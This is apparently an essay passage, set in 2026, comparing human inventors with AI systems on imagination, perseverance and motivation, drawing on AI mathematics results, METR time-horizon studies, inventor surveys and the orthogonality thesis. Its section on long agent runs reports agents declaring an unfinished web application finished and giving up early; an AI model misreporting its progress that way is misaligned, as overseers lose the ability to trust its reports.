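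Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes how the model proved that if five colours were enough, they would also be enough for a certain tidier kind of painting, and then proved that no such painting exists. Gasarch had first assumed that the model had searched for a larger arrangement of points. Mathematicians had studied tidy paintings before, but only to prove things about those paintings. Gasarch believes that using them to prove something about all paintings is new, and calls this a clear case of a problem where searching had reached its limits and the model found another approach.

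Leech and colleagues describe a similar change of approach in a problem about equations. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because the natural way to extend this result required a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof shows that no such algorithm exists for fractions either, and it does not use the formula.

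Some of the most important results look less original. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version of it, which Leech and colleagues rank among the release's most staggering results. Yet the paper on the weaker version describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

PCR and most patents only recombine what was already known, and one could say the same of such a proof. If PCR took imagination, then joining two methods that specialists had kept apart should count as imagination too. By that standard, the models that produced these proofs have imagination, at least within mathematics and for problems that people give them.

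### Ten billion billion curves

The search for high-rank elliptic curves went differently. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent solutions needed, along with at most a few special ones, to generate every solution in which *x* and *y* are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024.

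In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other. According to Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, they used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the field well. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that he announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with Claude. The record has since reached 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives the equation of one such curve and 32 independent points on it, so anyone with suitable software can check the result.

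All the new curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He found that slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way produces curves of unusually high rank. AI made it possible to examine far more slices. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about ten billion billion curves, three of which are known to have a rank of at least 32. Li also found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's. This goes beyond faster searching but still applies the same method.

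Nobody knows whether ranks can rise without limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, told Quanta that settling this would probably take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have been a sign that somebody had a general method. The records did not come, and Combes sees no hint that any person or machine has such a method.

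This is a useful corrective to the proofs, but it is not strong evidence of a general limit. OpenAI's model left about nine in ten of its 4,000 problems unsolved, so one more unsolved problem is unsurprising. The search also had a public leaderboard, and its users had little reason to look for another technique while the old one kept producing records.

### Choosing which idea to pursue

The proofs were selected by checking them in Lean, AlphaEvolve's programs by scoring them with evaluators, and the agents' methods at Anthropic by counting the faults that remained. Many inventions can't be tested this way at the start. Carlson had to decide for himself which of his 400 ideas deserved years of work, because no program could have scored them.

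*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures this kind of judgement in AI systems by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimate that a human expert would agree 77% of the time. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

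In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% does not necessarily mean that Astra's judgement is worse than chance. But the models' ability to solve problems rose steeply over the same year, and the test showed no sign that their judgement improved with it.

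Experts are not very reliable judges of untested ideas either. In Si and colleagues' first study, reviewers sorting proposals into better and worse agreed with one another only about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also preferred the model's ideas, which then did worse than expected when people carried them out. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, so a model could score badly because its judgments are wrong or, less probably, because the experts missed something. Finding out which would require carrying out both proposals in each pair, and a single proposal took more than 100 hours in Si and colleagues' follow-up.

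## Perseverance: repeated attempts by people and by machines

Even a good idea usually fails the first time someone tries it. Perseverance is continued effort on a problem despite failure, and its simplest benefit is more attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another. Then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 give 99%.

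| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Greater intelligence raises *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and perseverance raises *n*, the number of attempts. While *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *n*, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Ten attempts at 10% each are about as good as 100 attempts at 1%. If attempts take little time and money, a mediocre inventor who makes ten times as many can keep up with a much better one.

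More attempts don't help if each has no chance of success. Carlson could never have copied a page by dusting powder over a plate with no photoconductor on it, however many times he tried. Attempts that repeat one another don't help either. If 1,000 attempts use only ten different approaches, each with a 1% chance of working, the overall chance of success is about 10%, compared with over 99.9% if all 1,000 approaches were different. This is a particular problem for AI systems, since copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas.

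Many projects also need a long series of steps to go right. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 1,000-step project about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, the project succeeds 37% of the time. This small gain in reliability helps as much as thousands of extra attempts. It matters much less to someone who can check each step, because they can redo a bad step instead of the whole project.

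### What inventors credit

Joseph Rossman, an examiner at the US Patent Office, asked 710 inventors which traits an inventor needs and published the answers in *The Psychology of the Inventor* (1931). The most common answer was perseverance, which 503 inventors named, compared with 207 for imagination, 183 for knowledge and memory, 151 for originality and 113 for analytical ability.

Rossman also asked the inventors why they invented. The most common answers were love of inventing (193) and a wish to improve things (189), followed by money (167) and need (118). Only 27 mentioned prestige. Enjoyment may explain some of the perseverance, since a failed attempt is less of a loss to someone who enjoyed making it.

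The survey reached only people with patents, so it missed those who had worked just as stubbornly on a hopeless device and patented nothing. Inventors also probably overrate the role of effort, because they remember their own years of work but few of them know how their reasoning compares with other people's.

Later research has also found that inventors are persistent but has not clearly explained why. *A Two-Path Process Model of Invention* (Mieg, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) draws on six years of work with independent inventors in Germany. When members of the group gave inventors standard personality tests, the only robust result was very low neuroticism, meaning high emotional stability. This stability should help people tolerate constant failure, but many emotionally stable people never invent anything.

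### Cox's geniuses and Terman's men

In 1926 Catharine Cox, a psychologist who worked with Terman at Stanford, published a study of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. She estimated their IQs from biographical records of what they had done when young, and had 100 of them rated on 67 character traits. She concluded that high intelligence with the greatest persistence leads to more eminence than the highest intelligence with somewhat less persistence. Among these already eminent people, estimated IQ correlated at only about 0.16 with how eminent they were.

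Her conclusion may be right, but the method is biased towards it. The raters worked from biographies, whose writers knew whether their subjects had succeeded. A biographer will call someone who spent 20 years on a theory persistent if it was successful and obstinate if it was mistaken, and the person with the mistaken theory may never have a biography. The IQ estimates are also rough, which weakens any correlation with them.

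In 1940, when the boys Terman had selected were about 30, he and Melita Oden identified the 150 most successful men and the 150 least successful. The two groups' average childhood IQs differed by only about five points. The men rated themselves on a number of traits, and their wives and parents rated them too. The traits on which the groups differed most included persistence in accomplishing ends, self-confidence and having definite goals.

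By then, however, the raters knew which men had succeeded, and a wife may easily describe a successful husband as persistent. The successful men also tended to have better-educated fathers. IQ also could not have separated the groups very well, because Terman had chosen all of these men for their high scores, and Stanley needed a harder test to find differences at that level. Success here mostly meant career success, so the comparison provides little evidence about inventors in particular.

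### Edison's battery and Dyson's cyclones

Popular books on perseverance usually say that Thomas Edison failed 10,000 times before he made a working light bulb. The story seems to come from his work on a storage battery about 20 years later. His associate Walter Mallory recalled in a biography published in 1910 that Edison had made over 9,000 experiments without finding what he wanted. When Mallory sympathised, Edison replied that he had plenty of results, because he now knew several thousand things that wouldn't work. The figure relies on Mallory's memory, and testing a mixture of chemicals in a cell is a much smaller attempt than building a new lamp.

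By his own account, James Dyson built 5,127 prototypes of his bagless vacuum cleaner between 1979 and 1984, and the last one worked. That is nearly three a day for five years, so most must have been small alterations to the cyclone, the cone that spins dust out of the air, rather than complete machines. Dyson says he changed one thing at a time to see what difference it made.

Both men learned something from each failure about what to try next, so *p* presumably rose as they went along. The formula with a constant *p* would understate the value of perseverance like theirs. It would also leave out how much their progress depended on working out what each failure meant, which takes intelligence.

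### More attempts and more hits

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued for decades that creative people can't reliably tell their hits from their misses in advance. He calls the resulting pattern the equal-odds rule. On average, about the same share of a scientist's papers become important whether the scientist publishes a lot or a little. The scientists with the most hits therefore tend to have the most papers and the most misses.

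Inventors' output is similarly lopsided. Mieg and colleagues cite a survey in which the top tenth of inventors produced over 40% of the patents. They also cite a study of tennis rackets in which independent inventors held more than their share of both the most and the least influential patents. But having many patents isn't enough to make money. In their own research, some independent inventors in Berlin held large numbers of patents that never reached the market, and about two thirds of those they studied earned less than €5,000 a year from inventing.

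The equal-odds rule doesn't show that anyone could have more hits by making more attempts. People with better ideas also attract more funding and assistants, which let them make more attempts. If a weaker researcher wrote twice as many papers, the additional ones might be worse.

Yian Yin and colleagues studied repeated attempts in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (2019). Their largest dataset covered more than 770,000 applications for US National Institutes of Health grants. People who eventually won a grant had made about as many attempts as people who never did, but they tried again sooner after each rejection. The researchers explain this difference by how much of their earlier attempts people reuse and improve. Applicants who started again from scratch gained little from their earlier failures.

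People tend to overestimate how much others learn from failure. In research described by Fortune, the psychologist Lauren Eskreis-Winkler asked people to guess what share of people with an opioid addiction enter treatment after an overdose. They guessed 51%, but the true figure was 17%. Although addiction differs greatly from engineering, stories about inventors who learned from failure probably encourage the same mistake.

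### Stopping too early

Most people seem to give up on a creative task too soon, at least when the task is short. In *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance* (2015), Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren asked students to spend ten minutes listing things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students then predicted that they would think of about 10 more in another ten minutes, but they produced about 15. The pattern held across seven studies, including one with professional comedians.

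Lucas and Nordgren think that when ideas become harder to produce, people take this as a sign that they are running out. Their later paper, *The creative cliff illusion* (2020), found that people expect their ideas to become less creative as a session goes on, but creativity stays level or rises. The obvious ideas come first, so someone who stops when the work gets hard may have listed mostly obvious ones.

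These sessions lasted only minutes, though, and the students lost almost nothing by working ten minutes longer, whereas an inventor who carries on for another year gives up a year's income.

### Grit

The psychologist Angela Duckworth introduced the term "grit" in 2007 for perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Her questionnaire has two parts, one on sustained effort and one on keeping the same interests over time. *Much Ado About Grit* (2017), by Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, pooled research on 88 samples and nearly 67,000 people. Grit had a correlation of 0.18 with academic performance, or about 3% of the variance, and sustained effort accounted for most of it. Grit also had a correlation of 0.84 with conscientiousness, a long-established personality trait, so the two are largely the same.

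Grit seems better at predicting who stays than who excels. In a 2019 study of more than 11,000 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, Duckworth and colleagues found that the grittier ones were more likely to get through the gruelling first summer, but cognitive ability predicted grades better than grit did. Grit has also been a poor predictor of creativity. Magdalena Grohman and colleagues reported in 2017 that students' grit scores did not predict their creative achievement.

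Grit correlates with academic performance about as strongly as intelligence does with creative achievement, but this doesn't make grit as important as intelligence for inventors. School rewards steady work on problems a teacher already knows how to solve, while in invention the same steadiness can keep someone on a problem that has no solution. Nobody seems to have given the grit questionnaire to a large population and then counted their patents, as Aghion and colleagues did with IQ.

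### Inventors told to stop

An agency in Waterloo, Ontario, has for decades assessed inventions for a fee and advised inventors whether to continue. Astebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza surveyed its clients for *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007). Of those advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time on them.

The advice was good. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that of 411 projects with the agency's lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. Some might have succeeded if their inventors had ignored the advice. But if about half of the inventors carried on, as in the survey, then about 200 projects continued and all of them failed, so the true success rate is unlikely to be much above 1.5%.

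Even inventors who don't get this advice are unlikely to make money. According to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*, an independent invention has a 7% chance of reaching the market, and 60% of those that do lose money, so fewer than three in 100 make any. But in an earlier study of 1,091 inventions that the agency had assessed, Åstebro found six with returns above 1,400%. Perseverance may therefore be worth more to society than to most inventors who persist, because everyone benefits from the rare success while each failed inventor bears the losses alone.

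Åstebro and colleagues found that inventors are more overconfident and more optimistic than other people, but that only optimism affected whether they carried on. After being told to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Inventors who had already spent more also went on to spend more, although money already spent has no bearing on whether further spending is worthwhile. Similarly, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza, 2004) found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the advice to quit.

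An inventor's persistence is a poor guide to whether the invention is any good, because it also depends on how other people react. According to AlphaGalileo's *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?*, entrepreneurs become more committed to a business when someone tells them it will fail. University of Miami's *Why some innovators persist and others quit* (2025) describes research in which innovators' persistence often depended more on support from colleagues than on the idea itself.

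A more rational inventor would treat each failure as evidence about *p*. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be impossible or to be soluble with a 1% chance of success per attempt. After 100 failures, the chance that it is soluble has fallen from 50% to 27%, and after 460 it is about 1%. Each failure therefore adds to the reason to stop, unless the attempts are getting closer to success, even if the run of failures later makes a good story.

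### What repeated attempts buy an AI system

Machines don't get bored or run out of savings, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once. Bradley Brown and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They had a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, try to repair 300 real software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them on the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts.

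This large gain beat the best result that any system of the time had achieved with one attempt, but it is far less than the formula predicts. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being repaired on each attempt, five attempts would have reached 56%, and 250 would have repaired practically all of them. The model had a good chance on some faults and little or none on others, and extra attempts were mostly wasted on both kinds. The gain also depended on automatic tests that could recognise a successful repair. In tasks without such tests, the researchers' methods for picking the right answer stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

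A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, showed the same split. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports its results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its average success rate was close to 50%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks, but GPT-5 solved only about two thirds at least once. METR normally makes six runs per task, so "never" means six failures. If GPT-5 had a 10% chance of solving a task on each run, it would still fail all six runs more than half the time. It might therefore have solved some of the remaining tasks if given 50 attempts.

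Repeated attempts help only when a model has some chance of success, and more capable models have that chance on more tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 out of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. It solved only four of them reliably, so repeated attempts made a big difference on the other ten.

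### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and use those times to find the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the agent's stamina, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could do them at the same time. An example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new faults and the worker has to remember what has already failed.

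By this measure, AI agents have improved very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

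The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried. But people differ so much in how long they take that the horizons could be out by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

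Models do worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. More attempts would help little with work like this, because somebody would have to read them all and might find none that was any good.

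### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks set by the company's researchers. In October 2026 they finished without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

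If agents failed only because they made mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%, so accumulated mistakes can't fully explain the failures. Some tasks were probably too hard for the agents at any length, and others easy enough to finish even when long. Researchers may also have delegated long tasks only when they expected them to go well. OpenAI cautions that changes in what people delegate could account for part of the improvement since March.

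Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. He is right that everyday research is messier than a benchmark, but these ratios overstate the difference in ability because impossible tasks affect them strongly. If just over a fifth of the tasks people assign are impossible as described, no agent can reach 80% success, however short the tasks are.

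### How long runs fail

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) has the most detailed count of failures, though it is now rather old. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR read through 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. It wasn't necessarily quicker to quit, because it had solved many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

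Agents can also stop early because of poor memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project has to pass from one session to the next. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes agents assigned to build a complete web application. Some tried to build everything in one session and reached this limit halfway through. Later, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the project finished. Anthropic addressed this by starting with a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and having each session complete one, test it and leave notes for the next.

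Errors can also make further errors more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a task that needed no ideas. The models had every fact and the full plan, and only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Their accuracy still fell as the steps went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this further drop. A person who notices a string of mistakes may slow down and take more care, whereas the other models apparently kept making them.

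### Sixty hours, 11 days, 24 days

Since then, agents have completed some very long projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

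Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that in September dozens of agents working under one researcher finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. The theorem says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had completed a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification is a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

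Checking makes perseverance on this scale possible. Without it, an agent that gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right half the time has about one chance in 10^301 of getting them all right. If a program such as Lean checks every step and the agent can try each one up to 20 times, the chance of finishing is 99.9%, and the agent needs only about 2,000 attempts on average. Wrong steps never get into the proof, so errors can't accumulate, and dozens of agents can work on different parts at once.

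Both of these projects also had a human proof to follow. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so nobody doubted that enough correct steps would lead to a proof. Inventors rarely have that assurance. The search for an attack on HAWK was closer to an inventor's situation, because two years of expert review had found no such weakness and there might have been none to find. We can't tell from this one success how many other $100,000 searches would find nothing.

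## Motivation: why people invent, and what directs an AI system

Motivation brings people into inventing, leads them to one problem rather than another, and keeps them working on it. A motive can do one of these without doing the others. Carlson's work on patents constantly required copies of documents, which explains why he chose to work on copying. It doesn't explain why he became an inventor when others in the same job put up with the nuisance, or why he kept at it for two decades.

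### Who becomes an inventor

Even among the highest scorers in Finland, about 95% of men had no patent, and women patented far less than men. Bell, Chetty and colleagues looked for the reasons in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017) by linking American patent records to tax returns. Of the children born in the early 1980s to parents in the top 1% of incomes, 8 in 1,000 had applied for or received a patent by 2014, ten times the rate for children from families with below-median incomes.

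The researchers also had test scores for children who had attended New York City's public schools. Among these children, 1.93 per 1,000 from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the rest. When the researchers reweighted the poorer group so that its mathematics scores at about age eight matched those of the richer group, its rate rose to 0.96 per 1,000, which closes 31% of the gap. Scores at about age 13 account for 48% of the gap, but they also reflect five more years of unequal schooling. Early scores explain almost none of the gap in invention rates between boys and girls.

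A test taken at age eight measures ability only roughly, so true ability might explain more than 31%. But among children with scores in the top 5%, those from richer families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors. High ability seems to lead to invention much more often when something else in a child's life also encourages the child to invent.

### Amplifiers and antennas

Bell and colleagues think the missing factor is childhood exposure to people who invent. About 18 in 1,000 children of inventors became inventors, compared with 2 in 1,000 other children. Inherited ability could explain that difference, so the researchers looked at what the children invented. American patents fall into 445 narrow classes, and the researchers treated two classes as close if many inventors patent in both. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in exactly their father's class, but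 fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 did so in the class closest to it. Inherited ability is unlikely to explain that gap, because a talent for electronics would help a child invent antennas as well as amplifiers.

The same pattern holds for places. Bostonians who grew up in Silicon Valley are more likely than their neighbours to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, a centre of medical-device manufacturing, are more likely to patent medical devices. Children follow the example of local inventors of their own sex. Bell and colleagues estimate that the gender gap in invention would be half as large if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones.

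This is persuasive evidence that exposure affects which field people invent in, but weaker evidence that it affects how many people invent. The researchers calculate that having an inventor for a father raises a child's chance of inventing by at least 35%, but they count every child who invents in the father's field as an extra inventor. Some of these children might otherwise have invented in a different field, such as antennas instead of amplifiers. People who grew up in an inventive area and then left were still more likely to invent than their new neighbours who had grown up elsewhere. Exposure therefore probably does create some inventors, although families in inventive areas may differ in other ways.

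Exposure can also give a child knowledge and contacts, as well as motivation. A parent's colleague can make a child want to invent, but can also teach them about amplifiers or find them an internship. In a revised abstract, Bell and colleagues favour role models and networks over school quality as explanations for the field-specific effects of exposure, because a good school should help in every field.

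They are more doubtful that money draws people into invention. In their model of career choice, cutting inventors' taxes does little to attract new ones, because the most cited inventors already earn more than $1 million a year in their forties and people who never meet an inventor don't consider the career. This result comes from the model's assumptions rather than an observed tax change.

### Interests at 13

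Ability and interest are also distinct among very able people. In *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (2019), Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow followed up 677 members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. At 13, the members had taken the SAT and a questionnaire on how much they valued theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious matters. By 50, about 12% were eminent, including professors at leading universities, chief executives and award-winning journalists.

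Ability scores and values at age 13, taken together, distinguished people who became eminent in science and technology from those who became eminent in the humanities. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the scientific pattern was largely stronger mathematical than verbal ability, with relatively high theoretical and economic interests. The researchers used a formula developed to predict the participants' education at 23, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the later careers. It also worked for 605 graduate students in science and engineering, whom they followed for 25 years.

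Values helped separate people with similar scores. Vanderbilt gives the example of two teenagers equally gifted in mathematics. The one with strong theoretical and weak social values is more likely to end up in a research laboratory, and the one with stronger economic and social values is more likely to start a software company.

These findings about teenagers' values are correlational, and they include only about 80 eminent people across several fields, few of whom were eminent as inventors. Still, the result helps explain why so many very able people go into work that produces no patents.

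### What inventors want

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri and Mariani, 2007) reports a survey of the inventors behind about 9,000 European patents. The inventors rated six rewards from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Reward | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Improving the employer's performance | 4.0 |
| Satisfaction of showing that something is technically possible | 3.9 |
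| Prestige and reputation | 3.4 |
| Money | 3.1 |
| Career advancement | 3.0 |
| Better working conditions | 2.6 |

Money also ranked below the love of inventing in Rossman's survey. Inventors may rate money low because a high rating would sound greedy, or because they seldom receive any. Only 42% had been paid for the patent in question, and Spanish inventors, who were the least likely to have been paid, also gave money the lowest rating. Since everyone in the survey had a patent, it can't show whether inventors want different things from other engineers.

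In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) studied 1,707 people with doctorates who did research and development in American companies, 40% of whom had not applied for a patent in the previous five years. Among people with similar jobs and training, those who scored one standard deviation higher on wanting intellectual challenge and independence had made 19% more patent applications, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on wanting a good salary had made 16% more. Those who wanted more responsibility had made fewer.

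Wanting money and wanting a challenge are therefore both associated with more patent applications, which doesn't fit the popular idea that true inventors are indifferent to pay. But the effects are small. The average was 3.7 applications, so 19% is about 0.7 of an application, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Before adjustment, the correlation between each of these motives and patent applications was about 0.05 or 0.06, well below the 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. The survey probably understates the importance of motivation, because almost everyone in it had already chosen a career in research and rated challenge near the top of a four-point scale.

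The most surprising result is that taking working hours into account barely changed the link between motives and patents, even though people who worked 59 hours a week applied for 87% more patents than people who worked 40. Motives must therefore affect patenting mainly through something other than hours. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives influence which projects people choose and how they think about them, but could measure neither.

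The researchers also can't show that the motives caused the patents. They recorded motives in 2001 but counted applications made in the five years to 2003, so many of the applications came first. Success might have given people a taste for challenge. The researchers found no sign that patenting changed people's motives between 2001 and 2003, which makes that explanation less likely, but a third trait, such as confidence, could still affect both motives and patenting.

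### Room to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

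In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story to introduce a question about funding. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, funded individual scientists rather than projects. It supported them for at least five years, let them change direction, and was lenient in their first review. Scientists who lost its support received money for another two years.

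Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same fields, had similar records and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. HHMI scientists also produced 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. The researchers take the flops as a sign of greater risk-taking, but 39% more papers would produce about that many more flops anyway. The better argument for risk-taking is that if HHMI scientists had simply improved, a smaller share of their papers should have been flops, but the share was apparently no smaller.

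The researchers intend their estimate to be causal, but HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Its selectors may have spotted people who were about to do their best work, and extra money or prestige may have helped them. The study also measured scientific papers, not inventions.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, assigned incentives at random. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, recipe, colour and price from more than six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district. The best location was the school, but moving there raised profits only if volunteers also changed most of the recipe, so their first attempts usually did worse.

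One group received a fixed wage, a second received half of its profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half of its profits from only the last ten rounds. The third group could therefore fail in the first ten rounds without losing pay, but still had a reason to find something profitable.

| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 40% |
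| Share of later profits only | 80% |
| Share of later profits, but the game could end early | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if it ended early | 65% |

People paid for profits from the first round onward tended to stay in the business district and adjust the recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored, but only 55% of them kept careful notes, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits. The threat of an early end removed nearly all the benefit of delayed pay.

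Random assignment makes this the clearest causal result on motivation here, but it is also the furthest from real invention. The game took about an hour, and players had only to find a best answer that was already in the program. Ederer and Manso doubled the success rate by changing how players were paid, which shows that pay can change where equally able people search.

### A chess program that plays to lose

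The separation between intelligence and goals is easier to see in machines. A simple chess program has a search, which works out the positions each move could lead to, and a scoring rule, which gives each position a number. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule, the same search will be just as good at finding moves that get the program's own king checkmated.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument is that reasoning can predict the consequences of each action, but those predictions don't settle which consequences to aim for. Some philosophers reply that a good enough reasoner would discover what is worth wanting, and would then want it. Even if they are right about some ideal reasoner, the chess program shows that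 a system can have considerable skill without discovering what is worth wanting.

The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't predict what developers will get. The same training produces both a language model's skills and its tendencies, so nobody can change its goals by editing one line of code. Developers can still give it a task, so it can invent without wanting to. AlphaEvolve looked for a faster way to multiply tables of numbers because somebody had written a program to score such methods. Its persistence came from a loop that generated new versions until the allotted computing time ran out. A person chose the problem, and the system didn't need to find it interesting.

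### Curiosity as a number

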